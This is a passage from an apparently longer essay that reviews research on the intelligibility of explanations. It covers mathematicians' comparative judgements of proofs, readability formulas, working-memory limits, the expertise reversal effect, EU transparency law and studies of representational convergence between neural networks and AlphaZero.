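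These figures compare groups, which agree more closely than individuals because personal differences average out. A standard formula for the reliability of averages suggests that if two halves of 19 people each correlate at 0.947, two individual judges correlate at only about 0.5. Part of the difference between individuals is chance, since 20 choices don't reveal anyone's preferences precisely. Some of the comparisons were also easy, because a computer's approximations can hardly explain why x must be exactly 1 or 4. The result is therefore compatible with considerable disagreement between individuals, and it conflicts less with the survey of 112 mathematicians than it seems to.

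The model implies that a judge would choose the proof by contradiction over the visual one about 94% of the time, although philosophers often use visual proofs as examples of explanation and consider proofs by contradiction unexplanatory. But the study included only one proof of each kind, and the visual one was a laborious sequence of 15 annotated pictures. Some judges may also have doubted that the visual one was a proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found disagreement among 94 mathematicians about whether a visual argument and a computer-assisted one were proofs.

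Lange had predicted that asking for an explanation of a result, beyond a proof, makes no sense if the result has no noteworthy feature. This equation has no obvious noteworthy feature, yet the mathematicians had no apparent trouble choosing.

### The same argument with more detail

The most informative comparison is between the Elementary and Two-column proofs, which contain the same argument. Both split 9x into 5x + 4x, which turns the equation into

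(x² − 5x)(x − 1) + 4(x − 1) = 0

and then take out the common factor x − 1. The main difference is that the Two-column proof gives much more detail. Even so, the Elementary proof scored 1.70 points higher, which means that a judge would choose it about 85% of the time.

If explanation depended only on the mathematical reasons a proof gives, the two proofs should have scored about the same. Wilhelm's measure of simplicity doesn't explain the difference, because it counts the lines of a fully formal version, and the formal versions of these proofs would be nearly identical. If a defender of an ontic account counted the words on the page instead, the One-line proof should have come first, unless the measure also penalized leaving out too much, and how much is too much depends on what readers can work out for themselves.

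Another possible defence is that these are two different proofs. Wagner (2025) uses historical and contemporary examples to show how hard it is to say when two texts contain the same proof. But even if layout is part of a proof's identity, the defender still has to say why one layout explains more than another without mentioning readers.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail would hinder readers who already know algebra. Educational psychologists have found that guidance which helps beginners can hinder experts. A 14-year-old might prefer the Two-column proof. If the suspicion is correct, the mathematicians were thinking about readers despite the instructions, probably readers like themselves or their students.

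### A shared property or a shared student

The agreement between the judges could mean that some proofs have more of a property that experts can recognize. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, say this agreement favors views on which experts' judgements track objective success. On their own view, a proof explains something if it provides understanding by meeting an "explanatory objective", such as unifying several results, and whether it does so is a matter of fact.

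On this view, we might expect mathematicians with different objectives to choose different proofs. D'Alessandro and Lehet suggest that people with no particular objective look for a general virtue such as transparency, which a proof has if it presents a compelling reason clearly. This would explain why the Elementary proof did better than the Two-column one. But they proposed it after the results were known. They also describe transparent proofs as "cognitively compelling and tractable", which makes transparency depend on what minds can handle. It therefore isn't independent of the audience, even if every mathematician recognizes it.

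Another interpretation, from Mejía Ramos and colleagues, is that mathematicians all understand polynomials in much the same way and may all have pictured the same typical student. If so, we should expect less agreement about complex proofs or specialized topics, where mathematicians know different things and have less idea of what a typical reader knows.

Such a test would work better with mathematicians who come from different fields but can all follow the proofs. Someone who can't follow a specialized proof can't recognize an objective property of it either, so disagreement between specialists and outsiders would be consistent with both interpretations. For example, number theorists and geometers could compare several proofs of a theorem that both groups use. The groups should produce similar rankings if explanation is a property of the proofs, but each should favour proofs that use its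 own methods if explanation depends on what the judges already know.

The closest later study, *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023), is about beauty. It used comparative judgement with 20 equations and found a correlation of 0.846 between the scores of British and Chinese mathematicians. When 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, the average correlation between random halves of the group was 0.643. This is well below the figure for the nine-proof study, as we would expect if agreement falls when the material becomes more varied. But the eight proofs were of different theorems and the question was about beauty, so we can't tell whether difficulty made the difference.

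The study does support another explanation for the conflict with Inglis and Aberdein's survey, which is that mathematicians may rank proofs similarly but have different standards for calling one "ingenious" or "profound". Five of the eight proofs came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and mathematicians agreed fairly well about which of the eight were more beautiful.

Comparing mathematicians with undergraduates can test whether years of research experience produce the agreement. Evans, Mejía‑Ramos and Inglis (2022) made this comparison in *Do mathematicians and undergraduates agree about explanation quality?* Ten mathematicians each wrote an explanation, and 16 mathematicians and 32 undergraduates then compared the explanations in pairs. Each group made 320 comparisons, and the two groups' assessments were largely consistent.

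So the agreement doesn't seem to depend on having done research. But the mathematicians might have been picturing students as the readers, and if they pictured them accurately, we would expect the same result. The students had also learned from mathematicians what a mathematical explanation normally looks like.

### What agreement shows about objectivity

Inglis and Aberdein distinguish agreement from objectivity, since everyone can be wrong in the same way and people can disagree about a question that has a definite answer. They doubt that the distinction matters much for explanatory proofs, because it is hard to see how a proof could be explanatory if no mathematician found it so. An ontic theorist could disagree about explanation, but a proof that nobody can follow isn't intelligible to people.

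Agreement also doesn't show that a property is independent of the people who agree. Almost everybody thinks honey is sweeter than milk, and a chemist could predict this from the sugar in each. But cats can't taste sweetness, so the judgement depends on human taste receptors as well as on the honey. D'Alessandro and Lehet similarly think people tend to gain understanding from the same sources because human minds are so alike. All the judges in these studies had studied mathematics at university, so the results can't separate what depends on the proofs from what depends on being human or having that training.

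The agreement is still useful to someone who wants to write intelligible proofs, because it suggests that one description of a typical mathematician may be enough for elementary material, with no need to model each reader separately. It doesn't show what that description should contain, because people can make the same choices for different reasons. In a doctoral thesis, Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them so.

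A more basic limitation is that none of the judges in these comparisons had to show that they understood anything. Kinnear and Inglis, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, asked undergraduates to read Cantor's proof that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than whole numbers. The students rated its aesthetic qualities, said how well they had understood it, took a 12-question test and summarized the proof in at most 40 words. Students who said they had understood the proof well tended to rate it higher, but the ratings were almost unrelated to how well students did on the test or the summary. Judgements of explanatory value may be a better guide to understanding than judgements of beauty. If they aren't, a proof that mathematicians agree is explanatory might leave readers with no more understanding than proofs the mathematicians ranked below it.

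## Readers described by a few numbers, tested against real readers

Some researchers have measured what readers do with a text, such as how quickly they read it, what they can work out from it, and whether they perform better afterwards, instead of asking them to judge it. Many of them use a thin reader model, which describes the reader by a few numbers, such as memory capacity, reading time or vocabulary level. This is a compromise between leaving the reader out of the definition and describing their whole mind. If it worked, a machine could optimize its results for intelligibility using very little information about people.

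### Readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from features that a computer can count. J. Peter Kincaid and his colleagues developed one for the US Navy in 1975, building on earlier work by Rudolf Flesch. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates which American school grade a reader must have reached to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

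Here are its scores for two short sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| My grandmother's refrigerator is unbelievably noisy. | 6 | 17 | 20.2 |
| Not all soft sheaves are flabby. | 6 | 7 | 0.5 |

For the first sentence, 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 17/6 − 15.59 is 20.2. American students finish high school in grade 12, so this score implies eight more years of study. By the same formula, the second sentence should suit a six-year-old, but it is about sheaves, which mathematicians use to keep track of information attached to the parts of a space. "Soft" and "flabby" are technical terms for two kinds of sheaf. Hardly anyone without advanced training in mathematics could say what the sentence means.

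This test is unfair because Kincaid's team meant the formula for whole passages of ordinary prose, where long words and sentences often accompany difficult material. But the example still shows what kind of information the formula lacks.

The formula's weights implicitly describe a reader, because Kincaid's team chose 0.39 and 11.8 to fit data on how well people had understood various passages. The Dale–Chall formula describes its reader more explicitly, with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders reliably understood. It counts every other word as difficult.

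Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested such formulas by recording the eye movements of 638 adults as they read newspaper articles. Participants read some paragraphs in their original form and others in a version simplified by language teachers. Comparing two versions of the same paragraph kept differences in topic from affecting the results. Simplification reduced the time spent looking at each word by an average of 12 milliseconds for native English speakers and 32 milliseconds for others.

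The teachers cut the average sentence from about 21 words to 17, which alone lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade by about 1.5. But this formula and the other readability methods tested, including commercial systems used in schools, were poor at predicting how much easier a particular simplification would make a text to read. Basic properties of the words, such as their length, frequency, and surprisal, usually predicted this better. Surprisal measures how improbable a word is given the words before it. For example, a word with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of five bits.

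Word length and frequency are very simple measures, so the formulas' poor performance doesn't show that models that describe readers by a few numbers can't work. Designers fitted many of the formulas to comprehension test scores, which may depend on different features of a text than reading speed does. Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read would be far better, but nobody had such data. The experiment also doesn't show that the formulas are bad at predicting comprehension, because people can read the sentence about sheaves quickly and understand none of it.

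Surprisal, which tended to be the best predictor, depends on a lot of information about people. Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated it with a language model that had learned from a large amount of human writing which words people tend to use next. A program that used surprisal to choose its words would therefore contain an implicit model of people.

### How much a reader can hold in mind

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory holds about seven chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit because of what they already know. A telephone number that follows the Fibonacci sequence, for example, is one chunk to someone who knows the sequence.

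Nelson Cowan later put the limit at four chunks, give or take one. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored* explains that this lower figure applies when experimenters minimize the help people get from grouping items and from long-term memory.

Psychologists still disagree about what the limit consists of. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex* describes two views. In the first, memory has a fixed number of slots, and any items that don't fit are lost. In the second, people can store any number of items, but each additional one makes the others less precise. If the second view is right, "four" is a useful rule of thumb rather than the actual capacity of memory.

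Programmers have used these numbers to make machine output easier to understand. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for learning chess endgames that limited the definition of each concept to about seven clauses. But a program can always satisfy such a limit by splitting a long definition into short ones. A definition of 100 clauses might become twenty definitions of about five clauses each, leaving the reader with twenty new concepts to learn.

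### What slows people down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity hinder readers most by asking people to apply sets of rules by hand. Participants were told that the rules came from a machine that had studied aliens and learned which foods or medicines to recommend. A typical rule might recommend grains or vegetables for an alien who was calm on a rainy day. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

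Some sets of rules introduced new concepts by giving a name to a combination of conditions and then using the name in later rules. Others spelled out the whole combination each time. These are the estimated effects on how long people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Effect on time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more item in each recommendation | About 2 seconds longer |
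| One more new concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| Spelling out the concepts instead of naming them | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |
| Repeating a condition once more | 1 or 2 seconds longer, possibly by chance |

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed. The results suggest that a designer who wants to limit the time readers need should worry more about new concepts than length. Going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds about nine.

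It is surprising that naming concepts made the task harder, since names make human mathematics so compact. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, so it didn't save much reading, and people had no time to get used to it. A mathematician who learns what a prime number is will use the concept for decades, so these experiments measure the initial effort a new concept requires but little of its benefit.

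The pattern was similar for food and medicine and for all three tasks, which gives some hope of finding general limits. However, only 367 of the 900 people recruited passed the practice questions and met the other conditions for inclusion, and most participants were fairly well-educated North Americans. The experimenters also chose aliens as the subject so that no reader would have prior knowledge of it. This was a sensible way to isolate the effects of complexity, but readers outside a laboratory are rarely all equally ignorant of a subject.

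### The human window and the cognitive window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted machines to teach their findings to people. In 1988 he distinguished three kinds of machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes. In weak learning, a machine gets better at making predictions from data. In strong learning, it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. In ultra-strong learning, people can use what it expresses to perform better themselves. The test for ultra-strong learning, like de Regt's criterion, bases intelligibility on what people can do.

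Michie also suggested that people would be able to understand programs within a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as a class of programs that strike the right balance between storage and computation. In noughts and crosses, a table listing the best move in every position requires no calculation but has thousands of entries. The instruction to consider every possible continuation is easy to remember, but there are more than 250,000 possible games. People need something in between, such as "block your opponent, and otherwise try to make two threats at once".

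Ai and colleagues developed this into a more precise idea, the cognitive window. They measure the effect of an explanation by the difference between two averages:

effect = (score of people who study the explanation) − (score of people who study only examples)

All the test questions are new to the participants. If people with the explanation get 80% right and people without it get 60%, the effect is 20 percentage points. If the effect is negative, the explanation is harmful.

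The cognitive window has two limits. The first concerns how hard a rule is to learn. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through possible rules, and that an explanation does harm if there are too many possibilities for them to search. Suppose that a rule consists of n clauses, each based on one of m templates and containing at most j conditions, and that it uses p basic ideas. The number of possibilities is then

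mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

A group's limit is the value of this formula for the largest n that everyone in the group can understand. The other limit is on how hard the rule is to apply, estimated by counting the symbols a person would have to process while using it. For example, finding one legal move in a particular position requires processing 34 symbols. The explanation won't help if applying the rule takes as much processing as solving the problem with minimal knowledge.

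To test these ideas, the researchers needed a game that people didn't already play well, so they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns capturing nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

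A program learned to win a game and produced rules for positions one, two or three moves from victory. To win in two moves, for example, a player should leave the opponent with no threats and create two, since the opponent can block only one. The main trial recruited 58 people online who had been neither very good nor very bad at the game beforehand. During practice, half received explanations in words and pictures, while the others saw only which moves were correct.

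| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One | No clear effect |
| Two | Improved performance |
| Three | Worsened performance |

The results fit the cognitive window. The rule for winning in one move takes no less work to apply than the obvious method of looking for a winning move. The rule for two moves is short and saves work. The rule for three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, more than these people could manage.

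To estimate how many clauses people could manage, Ai and colleagues asked them to describe their strategies in their own words. They concluded that the limit was about two clauses for people recruited online and about four for a group of university students. The Island Game has four templates, two basic ideas and at most two conditions per clause, so the formula simplifies to 32ⁿ. This gives 1,024 possibilities for the online group and just over a million for the students, compared with about 34 billion for the seven-clause rule.

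These figures look more precise than they are. They come from participants' written answers in the same study, so the experiment didn't test a limit set in advance. In the student group, the final comparison was between seven people with explanations and two without. The trial is good evidence that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task, but much weaker evidence that the number of possible rules is the reason.

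An earlier set of trials, using ordinary noughts and crosses, found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that many adults already knew the game too well to benefit, while middle-school pupils were overwhelmed by the information. The two games have the same structure, so a rule for one is essentially as complex as the corresponding rule for the other, but whether a rule helps depends on what people already know. This is consistent with the cognitive window, which specifies only when an explanation will fail.

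### The average reader in European law

Lawyers also need a definition of intelligibility, because the European Union's data-protection regulation requires organizations to explain in an "intelligible" form how they use people's personal data. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) say this means that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. The Working Party, which advised the EU on data protection, expected organizations to use what they know about their audience. For example, a company dealing with working professionals can assume a higher level of understanding than one dealing with children. An organization that isn't sure can try out its notices on a panel of users or test how readable the notices are.

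According to IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, an earlier draft of the guidelines required organizations to identify their audience and find out the average member's level of understanding. The final version lets organizations use what they know about their audience to infer what people would probably understand. So the legal definition refers to a reader, but organizations may describe that reader with little more than an educated guess.

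In February 2025, the EU's highest court had to decide what this meant for an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit-scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had given her a poor rating. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its mathematical formula and the values it had used. Dun & Bradstreet argued that it had to protect its trade secrets.

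Under the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe its procedure so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail would not be concise and intelligible enough. Either could be correct and complete but still useless to her.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Lage and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support. Participants generally found it hardest to work out from the rules what would happen if one fact changed, and a company that gives customers the answer spares them that task.

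*Explaining Credit Scores* criticizes the ruling for neglecting the experts who could explain a complex formula to ordinary customers, and argues that they need the original formula to do so. The objection seems reasonable, since a statistician may understand a formula that means nothing to the customer. But it is a reason to give the formula to experts as well, not to treat it as an explanation for the customer. The ruling partly allows for this, because it requires companies that claim a trade secret to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

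### Chunks depend on knowledge

A model of the average reader may be good enough for privacy notices, which mostly concern everyday matters. Models that describe readers by a few numbers have a problem with more specialized subjects. People may be able to hold a roughly constant number of chunks in working memory, but how much information a chunk contains depends on what the person knows.

The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed this with chess players in 1973. They gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a chess position, then asked them to reconstruct it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about two dozen pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, all three players placed only about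 three correctly.

The master recognized groups of pieces that often occur together, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one chunk. He didn't have a better memory in general. The experiment involved only three people, but many later studies found the same pattern. They also showed that masters keep a small advantage with random positions, probably because a few familiar groups occur by chance.

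The same thing happens when people read mathematics. Someone who recognizes A − 2αB + α²C as a quadratic in α can hold it in mind as one thing, while someone who doesn't must keep track of the letters, signs and powers. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011) point out in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* that chunks can contain other chunks, so there is no obvious limit to how much one chunk can contain. We build paragraphs from phrases, phrases from words, and words from letters.

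A rule that an explanation must not exceed four chunks is therefore less simple than it looks, because to apply it we have to know which groups of symbols the reader will recognize. Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns. The number four describes the reader's memory, but most of the information needed to apply the rule is in the very long list of patterns the reader knows.

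### Texts that are better for one reader and worse for another

Experiments on learning have found cases where one of two texts is better for beginners and the other is better for experts. A thin model of the reader could rank texts wrongly in these cases. It might still rank them correctly if knowledge simply made every text easier, because the same text would then be better for both groups.

In the 1990s Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied trainees learning from electrical circuit diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagrams included written explanations. As the trainees gained experience, the explanations helped less, and eventually the trainees learned more from the diagrams alone. Kalyuga and his colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect. They argued that experienced readers can't easily ignore explanations they don't need, and that relating the explanations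 to what they already know takes up working memory.

Danielle McNamara and her colleagues found a similar reversal in 1996, when they gave school students different versions of a text about heart disease. Some versions were more cohesive, stating explicitly how their sentences were related. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the cohesive text, but those who knew more did better on questions requiring deeper understanding after reading the less cohesive one. McNamara argued that gaps in the text made these students use their knowledge to work out the connections, while the cohesive text let them read passively.

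A readability formula can also rate a text as harder when added cohesion should make it easier for beginners. "Blood flows back because the valve leaks" states a connection that "The valve leaks. Blood flows back." leaves the reader to infer, which should help someone who knows nothing about hearts. But its Flesch–Kincaid grade is more than three grades higher, because it is one sentence instead of two and contains a longer word.

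In later work with Tenaha O'Reilly, McNamara found that her reversal doesn't apply to everyone with background knowledge. Knowledgeable students who were also skilled readers could benefit from a cohesive text, while less skilled readers with the same knowledge still did better with the less cohesive one. An author choosing between the two versions would therefore need to know at least how much a reader knows about the subject and how well they read.

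Reversals like these are a problem for any measure that gives each text a single score. If one text is better for beginners and another is better for experts, whichever text the measure ranks higher will be the wrong choice for one group. More accurate weights can't fix this, because the measure also needs information about the reader.

A trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) showed a related pattern. Participants learned to find a faulty component in a circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possibilities. With eight equally likely faults, the best first test splits them into two groups of four, and continuing to halve the remaining possibilities finds the fault in three tests. Participants then had to apply the same idea to finding blockages in water pipes and searching an ordered list of numbers.

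Concise explanations written by experts helped people who had done well at the start. Explanations that language models produced from the same learned rules helped no more than studying examples alone. Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. The results aren't a full reversal, since neither kind of explanation was clearly better for weaker learners, but they suggest that even a short explanation depends on knowledge or skills that only some readers have.

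### Changing only the presentation

Experts and beginners differ in many ways besides what they know. Another approach keeps the readers and the proof the same and changes only how the proof is presented. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explorable Proofs*, with an interface that lets readers try a written proof on numbers they choose.

One of the theorems in their study is that if you multiply four consecutive whole numbers and add 1, the result is always a perfect square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25, which is 5². To prove it, call the first number n and multiply the outer pair and the inner pair separately:

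n(n + 3) = n² + 3n

(n + 1)(n + 2) = n² + 3n + 2

If we call the first product p, the second is p + 2. The whole expression is then p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)².

Readers can move a slider in the interface to change n and see the value of each expression at every step. When n is 1, for instance, p is 4 and the result is 5². Readers can also click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it. To support this, a language model translates the proof into Lean, and the system runs the translation on the chosen number.

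Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with this interface and another pair as ordinary text with a chatbot available. Afterwards they described the proofs from memory and answered questions about them. An instructor who didn't know which method each student had used preferred the interface users' descriptions in 78% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. On the remaining questions, the students averaged 2.6 out of 3 with the interface and 1.7 without it.

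The worked examples add nothing to the logic, because a proof for every n already covers n = 1. Like the sentences Morris added to her proof, they would not affect a measure based on the formal proof alone, but students seem to have understood one version much better. These students answered questions, whereas the layout comparison in the nine-proof study relied on mathematicians' preferences.

The study doesn't show which change made the difference. Students tried about eleven examples each with the interface but sent the chatbot fewer than three messages on average, so the main advantage may have been speed. The interface's novelty may also have made them pay more attention. Students put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order about equally well with or without the interface. An earlier project that added visual annotations to proofs was popular with students but didn't improve their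 comprehension, so extra help with presentation doesn't always work.

A thin reader model can explain part of the result. Keeping track of the values of n, p and p + 2 uses working memory, and the interface does it for the reader. Kambhamettu and colleagues call this incidental difficulty, as opposed to the essential difficulty of understanding why each step follows. But they add that what counts as incidental depends on the reader. A beginner may need to do the substitutions by hand to become fluent in algebra, so an interface that does them could remove useful practice. The researchers didn't test how much the students remembered later, so the study can't show whether this happens.

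### Limits that nearly everyone shares

Some limits apply to almost everyone, and a definition of intelligibility could make staying within them a necessary condition. The simplest limit is time. Even an expert wouldn't live long enough to check the million billion steps in the example of Humphreys's opacity. A program could test for this limit by counting steps or words.

The limits of memory provide another condition, but a program can apply it safely only where readers' knowledge doesn't help them remember. Even a chess master can't remember many pieces from a random position. Similarly, a proof is unlikely to be intelligible if one of its steps requires the reader to combine twenty unrelated facts in their head. If the facts form a pattern that some readers know, those readers may combine them easily. Paper and good software can also reduce how much people have to remember, so the limit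 applies only to what they must think about at once.

Every new concept also takes time to learn, but the six seconds in the alien experiments can't be a general figure, because most people need much longer to learn what a sheaf is. We can be fairly confident that no reader could follow a proof with a million new concepts, but a limit of five or fifty would depend on the concepts and the reader.

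A text can satisfy all these conditions and still be unintelligible to most people. "Not all soft sheaves are flabby," for example, takes a couple of seconds to read and contains very few items to remember. The conditions also can't be used to tell which of two texts is more intelligible when both satisfy them, as the two versions of the text about heart disease do.

We could add the reader's knowledge to the model, but it would need a separate number for each subject, because knowing chess doesn't help anyone understand sheaves. Even then, the model might miss what matters, since a reader who has studied quadratics may not recognize one written backwards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that a machine model what each scientist already knows and adapt its teaching to them. Such a model is no longer thin, but it doesn't have to describe everything about a person. A detailed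 record of the mathematics someone has learned would help a machine decide which steps to explain, but would reveal little about how that person makes decisions outside mathematics.

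## Experiments in which machines stand in for human readers

Testing explanations on people is slow, so some researchers test them on a machine that stands in for the reader. If a stand-in could predict what people will follow, we might be able to define intelligibility as what one machine can learn from another, without mentioning people. But a stand-in trained on human writing already contains an implicit model of people. What these experiments show therefore depends on what the stand-in was trained on, and on whether anyone compared its results with those of real readers.

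### How alike two networks are

If all capable machines came to represent the world in the same way, almost any of them could stand in for human readers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This resembles the idea behind natural latents, but the evidence comes from measurements of existing networks.

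A network represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one places close together. They couldn't compare the vectors directly, because the third number in one network's vector may be unrelated to the third number in another's. They gave photographs to vision networks and the photographs' captions to language networks. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the closest vectors, and they did the same for its caption. The score is the average proportion of these neighbours that a photograph and its caption share.

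With two neighbours instead of ten, for example, a photograph of a spaniel might be closest to photographs of a poodle and a fox, while its caption is closest to the captions for the poodle and a cat. The two lists have one neighbour in common out of two, so the spaniel scores 0.5.

Language networks that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision networks, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a lot or a little. With about a thousand photographs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The agreement is therefore far above chance, but most of the neighbours differ.

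Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and because large networks are better at finding good representations and tend to prefer simple ones. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two things match their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

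log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose umbrellas and puddles each appear in 10% of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 4%, the ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2. In the idealized world, every event has its own photograph and sentence, so these frequencies are the same in pictures and text, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

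Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph. More detailed captions produced more agreement between the networks, as we would expect from the argument.

### What survived re-analysis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Many similarity measures compare the whole arrangement of vectors, and their scores rise when the vectors have more entries, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144, so large networks can look more alike than small ones even if they have nothing in common.

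To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the captions no longer belonged to the photographs, then repeated the whole analysis many times. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time, and converted each score s above it to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

For example, if the threshold is 0.25, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. Scores below the threshold become zero.

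They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks and asked how closely similarity tracked the language networks' ability:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole arrangement (centered kernel alignment) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Whole arrangement (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

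So more capable networks do seem to be more similar in which things they place close to each other. But they aren't similar in how close they place them, since a measure sensitive to the distances between neighbours showed no similarity after correction. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same pattern when they compared language networks with networks trained on video.

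Other critics dispute that the networks are converging on reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them.

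*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse, or cow in the dark" and never make one. A second network that responds to the same pictures would get a perfect similarity score in either case. Someone trying to understand the machine's conclusions would still need to know which concept it was using.

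### Human judgements and human-made data

Networks' measures of similarity also match people's judgments to some extent. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language networks trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, with colours that look alike close together. They got roughly the same arrangement when they calculated similarities based on which colours occur near one another in photographs. They also cite experiments in which networks' measures of image similarity matched people's judgments, although the networks' training seemed unrelated to imitating human perception.

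The text and photographs in these experiments already contain information about human vision, so the results don't show that machines can arrive at human concepts without a model of people. People wrote the text, and they described colours as human eyes see them. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. Many birds have a fourth type, which can detect ultraviolet light, so a camera designed for them would record different similarities.

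People also choose what to photograph and which photographs to caption, so ordinary collections contain many dogs and kitchens but few molecules. The networks may therefore agree because they have all learned about the world at the scale at which people live, from records that people chose to make. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks, since a single-purpose system might do better with shortcuts that no other system shares.

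*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to human brain activity. If better networks represent reality more closely, and brains represent it too, then better networks should resemble brains more closely. But a strong resemblance wouldn't show that reality was the cause, because language networks learn from text that people wrote and could resemble brains for that reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers need machines that learned without human data.

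### Chess concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from activity inside its network. This is better evidence of convergence than the photographs provide, although people invented the rules of chess.

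The convergence may be only partial. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which they credit with its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

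Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a vector that matched the network's activity more closely along the continuation AlphaZero chose than along those it rejected. They preferred vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

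The researchers then tested whether another machine could learn each concept. They trained a second network that didn't already know the concept on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this training helped the network find AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that this test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

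Finally, Schut and colleagues removed concepts that people probably already had. They compared AlphaZero's games with games between human players and kept the concepts that depended on information found only in AlphaZero's. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

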